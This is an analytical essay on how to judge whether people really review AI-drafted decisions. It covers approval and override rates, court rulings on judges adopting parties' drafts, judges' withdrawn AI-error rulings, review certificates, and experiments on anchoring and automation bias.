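Approval rates are easy to collect and to misread. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. Rates in other fields range from 95%, for Spanish police following the risk-assessment system VioGén, to about 15%, for UC Davis doctors leaving AI-drafted notes unedited.

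These rates measure different things. A doctor who accepts nearly all of a note may still change a word, and a programmer may refuse a harmless command after thinking of a better approach.

Even for a single tool, an approval rate means little without the AI's error rate. If reviewers approve 99% of drafts and override 1%, they caught errors in at most 1% of drafts. The share of faulty drafts they caught is therefore at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate.

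| Share of drafts materially wrong | Largest share of errors that reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |

A 99% approval rate can come from an excellent AI with attentive reviewers or a poor one with inattentive reviewers. To tell which, the organisation needs people who know the work to check a random sample of drafts without seeing the reviewers' decisions. If they check 400 drafts and find 20 materially wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%. Reviewers who approved 99% of drafts rejected only 1%, so even if the true error rate were 3%, they would have missed at least two-thirds of the errors.

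The calculation gives only the maximum share of errors that reviewers could have caught. At a 1% error rate, they might have caught every error, or they might have overridden only correct drafts. An auditor has to look at the overrides to find out which.

Successful appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample of refusals. According to a congressional letter reported by ProPublica, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover older people, appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80% of those appeals. Cigna therefore reversed roughly 16% of all such refusals, but nobody knows how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some reversals may just reflect a corrected billing code.

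Software paid the claims in Cigna's 94% figure without a doctor, so that figure is not an approval rate for human review either. A checker would need to know how many of the remaining claims the doctors sent back for payment, but neither ProPublica's reports nor Cigna's public reply includes that number.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Privacy International, a London campaign group, has described a UK Home Office immigration tool that requires officials to give reasons when they reject its recommendation but not when they accept it. DLA Piper warned about this kind of imbalance, which can lower the override rate even when officials notice the tool's mistakes.

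Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an official who must explain each rejection in writing notices 40 of the errors. If each explanation takes ten minutes, rejecting all 40 would take nearly seven hours. A busy official might reject the ten worst and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 99%. Without the paperwork, the same official would have rejected all 40, and the rate would have been 96%. A manager who takes the 99% as a measure of the tool's accuracy may increase everyone's caseload, leaving even less time to write explanations.

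If rejecting a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it, a low override rate is weaker evidence that officials weren't paying attention. The other 30 wrong recommendations still affect people.

Cigna doctors could accept a whole batch of denials with one electronic signature, and they received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Pulling one claim from the batch to check the patient's history would have made a doctor's figures worse.

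An organisation can reduce the imbalance by asking officials for the same thing whether they accept or reject a recommendation, such as the page in the file that best supports their decision. A page reference is better than a free-text box because an auditor can look up the page, whereas people soon fill a text box with stock sentences. The organisation could also let officials reject a recommendation with one click and ask for the reasons later, in a sample of cases. It would still learn where the tool goes wrong, and rejecting a recommendation would take less work.

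### Targets for overrides

If a manager tried to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring everyone to override, say, 3% of drafts, staff would make pointless overrides just to meet the quota. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error still has to reject 20 correct drafts to reach 30 overrides. If those drafts would have granted benefits, 20 people will have to wait for money they were due, or may lose it. Axon's minimum-change setting for police reports creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

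An organisation can monitor override rates without setting a target for them. Suppose its last independent sample found that 5% of drafts were wrong, and one officer has approved 500 drafts in a row. A supervisor could have someone recheck a random selection of those approvals before drawing any conclusion. The supervisor should also have a selection of overrides checked, so that rejecting correct drafts counts against an officer. Some officers may override drafts only to appear independent, so the supervisor should also recheck some approvals from officers whose override rates look normal.

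## Questioning the person who signed

Logs and approval rates mostly show a reviewer's habits. A checker who wants to know what happened with one file could ask the person who signed it, or look at what that person has already certified. Courts had to decide how much this kind of evidence is worth long before AI, because judges sometimes adopt text written by the winning side's lawyers, and the loser then argues on appeal that the judge never really decided the case.

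### Judges who copied from the winning side

Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme. The city hired a 24-year-old man, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from it. An appeal court thought findings prepared this way called for closer scrutiny, and ruled for the city.

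The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). It saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on copying, includes an extract in which the Court also said that even findings copied word for word count as the trial court's. An appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous, meaning the evidence leaves it with a firm conviction that the judge made a mistake.

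The Supreme Court had better evidence than most people checking an AI draft will have. The judge had recorded a conclusion and the main reasons before seeing the lawyer's draft, the draft was still in the file, and the other side had stated its objections to it.

The English Court of Appeal had less evidence to work with in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013). The Crinions, a father and son, disputed their liability for trades with IG Markets that had lost more than €2 million. The trial judge lightly edited a Word file of the closing argument by IG's barrister and issued it as his judgment. The Crinions showed that 94% of the text came from the barrister, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013). The file's properties also listed the barrister as its author.

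Lord Justice Underhill held that a judge who borrows heavily from one side should make clear that he or she has fully considered the other side's case and exercised independent judgment. He called what this judge had done "thoroughly bad practice". The court still dismissed the appeal, because the judge's own additions addressed the Crinions' arguments just enough.

Further or Alternatively's *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013), a legal blog post, finds this odd. If the judgment was defective, it should not have stood, and if an extra 6% was enough to save it, other judges could save a lot of time by doing the same. The post suggests that the court was lenient because the case was easy. Underhill had seen no sign that the Crinions ever had a real defence. That also makes the outcome poor evidence of how careful the judge was, since a careful judge and a careless one would both have found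 for IG.

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a similar case in the same month. Eric Cojocaru had suffered brain damage at birth, and after a 30-day trial a British Columbia judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent and awarded $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs, mostly from the family's submissions, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). A majority of the provincial appeal court ordered a new trial, treating the copying itself as strong evidence that the judge had not examined the case independently.

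The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that copying alone is not enough to set a judgment aside. A court can do so only if a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would conclude that the judge did not put their mind to the issues and decide them impartially and independently. According to a University of Hong Kong summary, this judge had rejected some of the family's submissions and decided some issues in his own words.

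The Court then turned to the merits and upheld the judgment against only one defendant, according to Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013). Legally, then, the judge had decided the case independently and had still got most of it wrong. The Canadian test establishes whether a judge considered the issues, but not whether the judge would have caught a serious error in the borrowed text, which is what matters most to the losing party.

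### The presumption that judges did their job

Anyone who says that a judge merely signed someone else's draft has to overcome a presumption that judges do their duty. A later Canadian ruling, listed by vLex, cites *Cojocaru* for the point that this presumption is not easily displaced. In a 2007 case in LLRX's collection, the Georgia Court of Appeals rejected a complaint about an order that the winning side had drafted, partly because the complainant had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. A New York court reasoned in 2001 that a judge who adopts one side's findings has probably weighed the evidence and agreed with them.

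The presumption determines which side wins when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It isn't based on a measurement of how many judges read what they sign, so a checker should not treat it as a prior probability.

Evidence in the text can weaken the presumption. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a Georgia court had adopted the state's draft opinion word for word, including statements attributed to a witness who had never testified. The US Supreme Court said it had never decided whether findings deserve the usual deference when they contain signs that the judge may not have read them, and sent the case back to the lower courts. It was also concerned that the judge had apparently asked only one side for a draft and given the other no chance to respond. In Alaska, a judge who adopts findings that depart substantially from an earlier oral ruling must explain why.

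A decision's text can also count in the judge's favour. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a federal judge had adopted 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, typing errors included, and cited numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. But the judge had also made changes in 94 places, so the appeal court was certain that he had at least read the brief. The court still considered the findings inadequate.

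Some American courts don't simply presume that a judge exercised independent judgment. The federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held in 2005 that the record must contain evidence that the judge did so before adopting one side's findings. In 2004 it had refused to condone an entire opinion copied from one side's proposal, describing judicial opinions as "tangible proof" to the parties that the judge had wrestled with their arguments.

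An opinion is now weaker evidence of that. In 2013, a passage that fairly set out the loser's arguments and explained why each one failed was good evidence that the judge had worked through them, because the judge would usually have had to write it. A language model can now write the same passage in seconds, add citations to the record, and remove the partisan tone typical of a lawyer's draft. These features therefore have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than they had when the courts developed their tests.

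### Why lawyers usually can't question the official

If the text can't show whether an official exercised independent judgment, a lawyer might want to put the official under oath and ask what they read. American courts generally forbid this when the official is a judge or a government decision-maker. The leading case is *United States v. Morgan* (1941), which arose from an eleven-year dispute over what market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards.

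The Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates in 1933. The traders alleged that he had not personally considered the evidence, according to *Morgan v. United States*, Quimbee's brief of an earlier stage of the dispute. After the Supreme Court struck down the first order for procedural defects, the Secretary issued a new one. The trial court let the traders question him about how he had reached it, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates.

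The Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary's task to a judge's and wrote that questioning a judge like this would destroy judicial responsibility. Courts and government departments should respect each other's independence, and courts assume that officials, like judges, are people of conscience who can decide a case fairly. The rule is also practical, because if every loser could question the official, officials would spend much of their time defending old decisions.

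Later cases set out the exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court said that when officials have made formal findings, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them. Without such findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to learn why they acted. In 2019, the Court looked behind the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after evidence from inside the department indicated that the reason was contrived.

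AI drafting makes the second exception much less useful. A busy official who might once have refused an application without explanation can now attach two pages of reasons with almost no effort. The challenger must then make a strong showing of bad faith. Signing records like those in the Cigna dispute might provide it, but an applicant may be unable to get an agency's logs without first showing some reason to distrust the decision. It is also unclear whether a court would consider signing without reading to be bad faith or merely poor work.

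The rule protects only judges and government decision-makers, so patients' lawyers can question an insurer's doctors, and a defence lawyer can cross-examine a police officer who signed the Draft One acknowledgement. Even for the officials it protects, asking which software their office uses is less intrusive than asking what they were thinking.

In Britain, one tax adviser pursued that question through a freedom of information request. Thomas Elsbury noticed that letters from HMRC, the tax authority, rejecting research tax credits were suspiciously uniform. In December 2023 he asked whether the team responsible used language models. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it. It later refused to confirm or deny anything. A tribunal ordered it to answer,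 Craggs reports in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (2025). The answer could establish whether HMRC had used AI, but not whether anyone had checked the AI's work.

Where questioning is allowed, general questions such as "Did you review the draft?" are of little use, because nearly everyone will say yes. Questions about something that is in the file but missing from the draft, such as a supporting letter, work better. Suppose half of careful reviewers could still describe the letter, and 5% of careless ones could guess what it said. A correct answer would multiply the odds of careful review by 10, while a wrong answer would only cut them roughly in half, because careful people forget too. After a year, a careful reviewer who handles dozens of files a day may remember nothing about the file.

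### How the AI cases came to light

Two US federal judges publicly explained what had happened in their chambers, though to a senator and not under cross-examination. In the summer of 2025, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew rulings full of errors. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The judges confirmed suspicions that AI was to blame only after the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked them.

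Neals (2025) wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Defence lawyers reported the errors about three weeks after the opinion appeared. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The defendants asked for clarification, and he replaced the order within three days. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

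Both judges said that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, and that staff had released an early draft by mistake. Yet both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), and neither letter explains how a judge's signature came to be on a text that nobody had reviewed. Both letters also contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The shared wording doesn't make either account untrue, but it shows that even a personal explanation may have been partly drafted by someone else.

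In both cases anyone could confirm the errors by looking up a quotation, and the opposing lawyers had every reason to look. If the intern's research had been sound, the defence lawyers would have had nothing to report, and Neals might never have learned that ChatGPT was involved. The same is true of the Quebec judge's invented case law and of the electrical work in Kémy Adé's refusal. We can't learn from these cases how often officials sign a sensible AI draft without thinking about it, because such a draft gives nobody a reason to complain.

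In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, volunteered that he had used AI. Eleven taxpayers disputing about £15 million of tax wanted HMRC to hand over documents, and he decided their request on paper, without a hearing or witnesses. At the end of his decision, he wrote that AI had "principally" summarised the documents and that he had satisfied himself that its summaries were accurate. He added that he had not used it for legal research and that the judgment applied had been "entirely mine".

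McNall was following a principle from *Medpro*, another 2025 tax case, that a fair reading of a decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. RPC's *Upper Tribunal grants taxpayers permission to bring late appeals* reports that the Upper Tribunal faulted a lower tribunal in that case for copying from the parties' written arguments without showing that it had considered the taxpayers' submissions. The Court of Appeal ruled on HMRC's appeal in January 2026, but the judiciary's summary of *HM Revenue & Customs (appellant) v Medpro Healthcare Ltd & ors (respondents)* (2025) describes the appeal as being about guidance on late appeals.

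The rest of McNall's decision is better evidence of judgment than his statement about it. He noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and concluded that HMRC's search had probably been inadequate. He took a middle course on two of the five requests and refused another. He also ordered HMRC to disclose documents that hurt its own case, which he acknowledged departed from the usual rule. A reader still can't rule out that the AI suggested some of this, and an accurate summary can still leave out an argument. But the parties knew what they had submitted, and they knew what to check because he had disclosed his use of AI.

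In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant from Iran challenged the refusal of a work permit, arguing in part that software called Chinook had made the decision. Canada's Federal Court found that a visa officer had made it, with input that AI had assembled. The court held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI was involved, and it upheld the refusal. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI and only organises and displays information, so the court may have been wrong about the software.

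The ruling makes sense as protection for applicants against bad decisions, because the court overturns an unreasonable refusal no matter who wrote it. But it also means a well-written AI draft can survive review even if the officer never opened the file. The Nevada lawsuit, which failed because of judicial immunity, also left that problem unresolved.

### Whether a certificate adds anything

Many institutions respond to cases like these by having the signer certify that they reviewed the AI's work. Sceptics say this only determines whom to blame. Nearly everyone signs, because the work can't go out otherwise. If 99% of careful reviewers and 97% of careless ones sign, a signature multiplies the odds that the review was careful by 1.02. Adé's refusal letter carried such an assurance, even though it described someone else's job.

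Settling who is to blame is still useful. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that it ultimately makes no difference that an intern or a clerk introduced the errors, because a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. A person who knows they will answer for a draft may read it more carefully. Suppose a certificate with real penalties raises the share of careful reviewers in an office from 50% to 70%. A checker should then have more confidence in all the office's files, even though they still learn almost nothing about any one file from its signature.

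Supporters of certificates can also point to *VP Evans*, where McNall listed the documents he had considered, what he had used AI for and what he had not. Each of these statements could be false, and someone with access to the AI tool's records could test some of them. There is nothing comparable to test in "I have reviewed this document and take responsibility for it". The sceptics are therefore right about the standard one-line certificate, but a detailed disclosure can add information, mostly because a checker can use it to work out which records to ask for.

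Wingate's new procedure goes further in requiring a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. This should stop most invented citations, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and it gives auditors a paper record to inspect. But staff could attach a case without reading it, so the procedure does much less to show whether anyone considered how the cases apply.

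Disclosure also depends on people being willing to admit they used AI. Neals's intern broke his unwritten ban on AI research and drafting and kept quiet about it. Neals has since put the ban in writing, while other judges and law professors would rather see courts embrace the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). When people can lose their jobs for admitting they used AI, a missing disclosure is weak evidence that they worked unaided. Even an honest signer can be wrong, because people misjudge how much a draft has influenced them.

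## How strongly a draft pulls its reviewer's judgment

A reviewer can read every word of an AI draft, think about it and honestly report having decided the case, yet reach a conclusion they would not have reached without the draft. Psychologists have measured this influence for half a century, first with arbitrary numbers and more recently with AI advice. Their experiments give a checker a rough idea of how often a conscientious reviewer will follow a wrong draft.

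### Measuring the pull of a number

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

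The usual measure of this effect is the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

When Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed this way of measuring anchoring in 1995, they also asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. Without such a group, researchers can tell that two anchors led to different answers, but not whether one or both shifted people's estimates. An office that gives every reviewer an AI draft has no such group, so its records can't show what reviewers would have decided unaided.

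### Sentences that followed the dice

An anchor can influence professional decisions as well as guesses about trivia, such as how many African countries belong to the UN. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime, knowing that a computer science student had made the demand. Those who considered the higher figure gave sentences almost eight months longer, about 35% of the 22-month difference between the demands.

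In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same researchers used demands that carried no information. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the experiments. Practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The researchers gave them a demand for three or nine months' probation and told them the number was random. In another version, junior lawyers produced the demand by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. In both versions, those given the higher number chose longer sentences.

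Ordinary legal work can also produce irrelevant anchors. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges awarded damages for a serious injury. Half first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for judges who saw no motion.

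More than one laboratory has found this effect, though its size is uncertain. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with an unanchored control group, an anchor moved answers by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which would put the typical anchored participant beyond about 72% of the control group. The researchers also found some evidence of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. They noted that there had been relatively little research on criminal cases apart from Englich's work.

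Anchors that shift people's numerical estimates may not change their decisions. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant anchors strongly affected doctors' risk estimates but not their choice of treatment. Making the doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the effect on their estimates, which is discouraging for institutions that rely on a signature to make reviewers careful.

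Whether anchoring matters for a refusal letter partly depends on how it works. According to one theory, considering a number makes people think of facts that fit it. In *Playing dice*, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. If this theory is right, AI-drafted reasoning may influence people more than a bare number does, because it supplies the supporting arguments. A rival theory holds that an anchor changes only how people translate their beliefs into numbers. A judge's view of the offence stays the same, but a different number of months seems to match it. The sentencing experiments would then be weak evidence about decisions to grant or refuse. Bystranowski and colleagues concluded that the evidence favours neither theory, so a checker needs experiments that use AI advice directly.

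### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

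Experience helped these radiologists, though it had not protected judges from irrelevant numbers. This is probably because a mammogram has a correct rating, and an experienced radiologist knows more that could contradict a bad suggestion. A judge cannot learn from experience the correct number of months for a twelfth shoplifting offence.

The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions could have raised their accuracy above its unaided level. A study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes, used unaided performance as the baseline. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

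In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians shown language model advice with planted errors scored about 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than physicians shown advice without them. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that this shows the effect of wrong information rather than of automation. A doctor who gets a wrong laboratory result or a bad tip from a senior colleague will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

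A 2026 follow-up tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians. A nudge leaves the wrong advice in place, so a trial like this can show whether doctors who see that advice can still be prompted to reject it. If they can, part of the 14-point loss came from checking too little. But the trial can't show whether doctors would have trusted a human adviser just as much.

To isolate the effect of where advice seems to come from, an experimenter has to give everyone the same wrong advice and vary only its apparent source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list saying which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the work had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh; for others, it had one correct answer and deserved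 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teachers what mark they would give.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark. Labeling the proposed mark as AI-generated increased that distance by about 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers, and by 0.2 points without adjustment. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

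These results mostly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Teachers could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but many still got it wrong when they believed a person had proposed the 5. The AI label made this somewhat worse, but only in one direction. No group graded the work without a proposed mark, so we can't tell how much of the 1.4 points came from the proposal rather than other causes, such as a habit of grading strictly.

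Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as competent. That explanation is less secure, because teachers answered questions about its competence only after grading. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh.

Someone checking a refusal has little reason to care whether the bias is specific to machines. An applicant whose officer trusted a wrong AI draft is no better off if the officer would have trusted a junior colleague's wrong draft too. A manager choosing a remedy has more reason to care, because warning staff about AI would address only the part of the bias that comes from labelling the draft as AI-written.

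An AI system's classification can also affect how people read later evidence. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI system classified patients with a fictitious disease as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it did nothing. Doctors who saw the results still thought it worked especially well for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. An officer who reads the draft before the applicant's file could make a similar mistake and read the file as confirming the draft's conclusion.

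### Whether written reasons help or mislead

The arguments in an AI draft might make an error easier to spot, or they might make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers have found some support for both.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) reports that on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts, and Okoone concludes that a rationale can make a recommendation more persuasive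 without making the decision more accurate.

Written reasons had better results in a radiology experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

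Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The researchers also measured how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, using the top entry when the AI gave a list. The ranges below reflect whether the AI's explanation was correct.

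| What GPT-4 provided | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone does not. Adding the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept right answers, and they accepted wrong ones about as often as without it. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. It was wrong in only four of those 20 cases, so the 30% is based on very few patients.

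The two experiments' results may differ because a radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, whereas someone judging a subjective criterion has nothing so definite to check a rationale against. If so, the written reasons in a refusal will mislead an officer most where the draft weighs evidence, which is also where its errors are hardest to find.

Telling people that AI wrote the reasons may not make those reasons less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy, which moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labeling the messages as AI-written didn't reduce the effect. Whether people form their own view first may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly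 when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

### When following the draft is reasonable

A reviewer who defers to an AI isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the odds that the officer is right are (0.80/0.20) ÷ (0.95/0.05), or a probability of about 17%, so the officer should defer. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, that probability rises to about 63%, and the officer should keep their own answer.

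Some of the deference in Dratsch's experiment was reasonable in this sense. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had good reason to think the system was more accurate than it was.

But an officer who always adopts the AI's draft will catch none of its errors. In the example with the better AI, adopting every draft would raise the officer's accuracy from 80% to 95% and remove any independent judgment. A department could defend that policy as accurate, but not while claiming that the officer's review protects applicants from the AI's mistakes.

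A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers deferred to the draft or independently agreed with it. Researchers who study court files have the same problem. Englich reports that judges' sentences closely follow prosecutors' demands in real cases, but prosecutors also ask for harsher sentences when the crime is worse, so the judges might have reached similar sentences on their own.

An experimenter can solve this by randomly assigning right or wrong advice to the same case and giving some participants no advice. If people who receive the wrong advice choose the wrong answer more often than people without advice, the advice is the cause. The experimenter can also tell participants how accurate the adviser is and calculate how far they should trust it. Any movement toward the advice beyond that is over-reliance. The dice experiment is clear evidence of anchoring because a number from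 a throw of the dice deserves no trust.

People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake when both work from the same scan, because whatever misleads one may mislead the other. The officer in the example above reads the same file as the AI, so the officer should also be wary of treating the AI's conclusion as independent evidence.

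Reviewers who distrust an AI's draft may still check it carelessly. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight but also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could therefore overrule good drafts out of overconfidence in their own judgment and approve bad ones because they checked too little.

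Large workplace trials usually vary who gets the AI, not whether its advice is right. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. This design can show how access changes judges' work, but not how often they would accept a wrong answer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more direct evidence against wholesale copying. The researchers tested whether software could distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They considered this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text, since pasted passages would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But if the chatbot's conclusions mostly matched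 those the doctors would have reached anyway, a doctor who accepted them without thinking would write much the same note as one who had worked them out.

### Whether reviewers notice the influence

Of the junior lawyers who threw the dice, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their sentence. The other 21% could account for the whole effect only if the number had greatly changed their sentences. Englich also reports that prosecutors' demands influenced defence lawyers, apparently without the lawyers noticing. Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

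*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. "I make the decision," one said, and most agreed that the responsibility was theirs. Some thought that younger or less experienced doctors might rely on AI too much, and three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by it. Similarly, the Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they corrected a harsh mark less when they thought AI had given it.

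A signer's denial that the draft influenced them is therefore usually honest, but it is still weak evidence of independence. Suppose 90% of uninfluenced reviewers deny being influenced, and so do 80% of influenced reviewers. A denial then multiplies the odds of independence by only about 1.1. An admission is more informative because it halves the odds.

Reviewers' behavior can be better evidence than their own accounts. *The Narrative AI Advantage* tracked evaluators' mouse movements and found that those who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective criteria overrode them more often. But people may look longer at a recommendation because they already disagree with it, so this doesn't prove that closer reading caused the overrides.

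### From a group average to one signer

The eight-month difference between the judges' sentences is an average. The student's demand may have moved every judge by about eight months, or about a third of the judges may have adopted it outright while the rest ignored it. A checker who knows only the average can't tell how much the demand influenced a particular judge's sentence.

When a draft was wrong, averages allow some conclusions about an individual reviewer. Suppose reviewers get a type of case right 80% of the time without a draft and 50% of the time with a wrong one. If a wrong draft never helps anyone reach the right answer, it misled 30% of reviewers, and another 20% would have been wrong anyway. So 60% of the reviewers who erred with the draft would have been right without it. A lawyer could then argue that an officer who signed a wrong draft would more likely than not have decided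 correctly alone.

The argument works only if the officer and the case resemble the participants and cases in the experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. The Greek teachers graded one imaginary student, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. An immigration officer has more reason to be careful than those teachers did, but also has a queue of other files.

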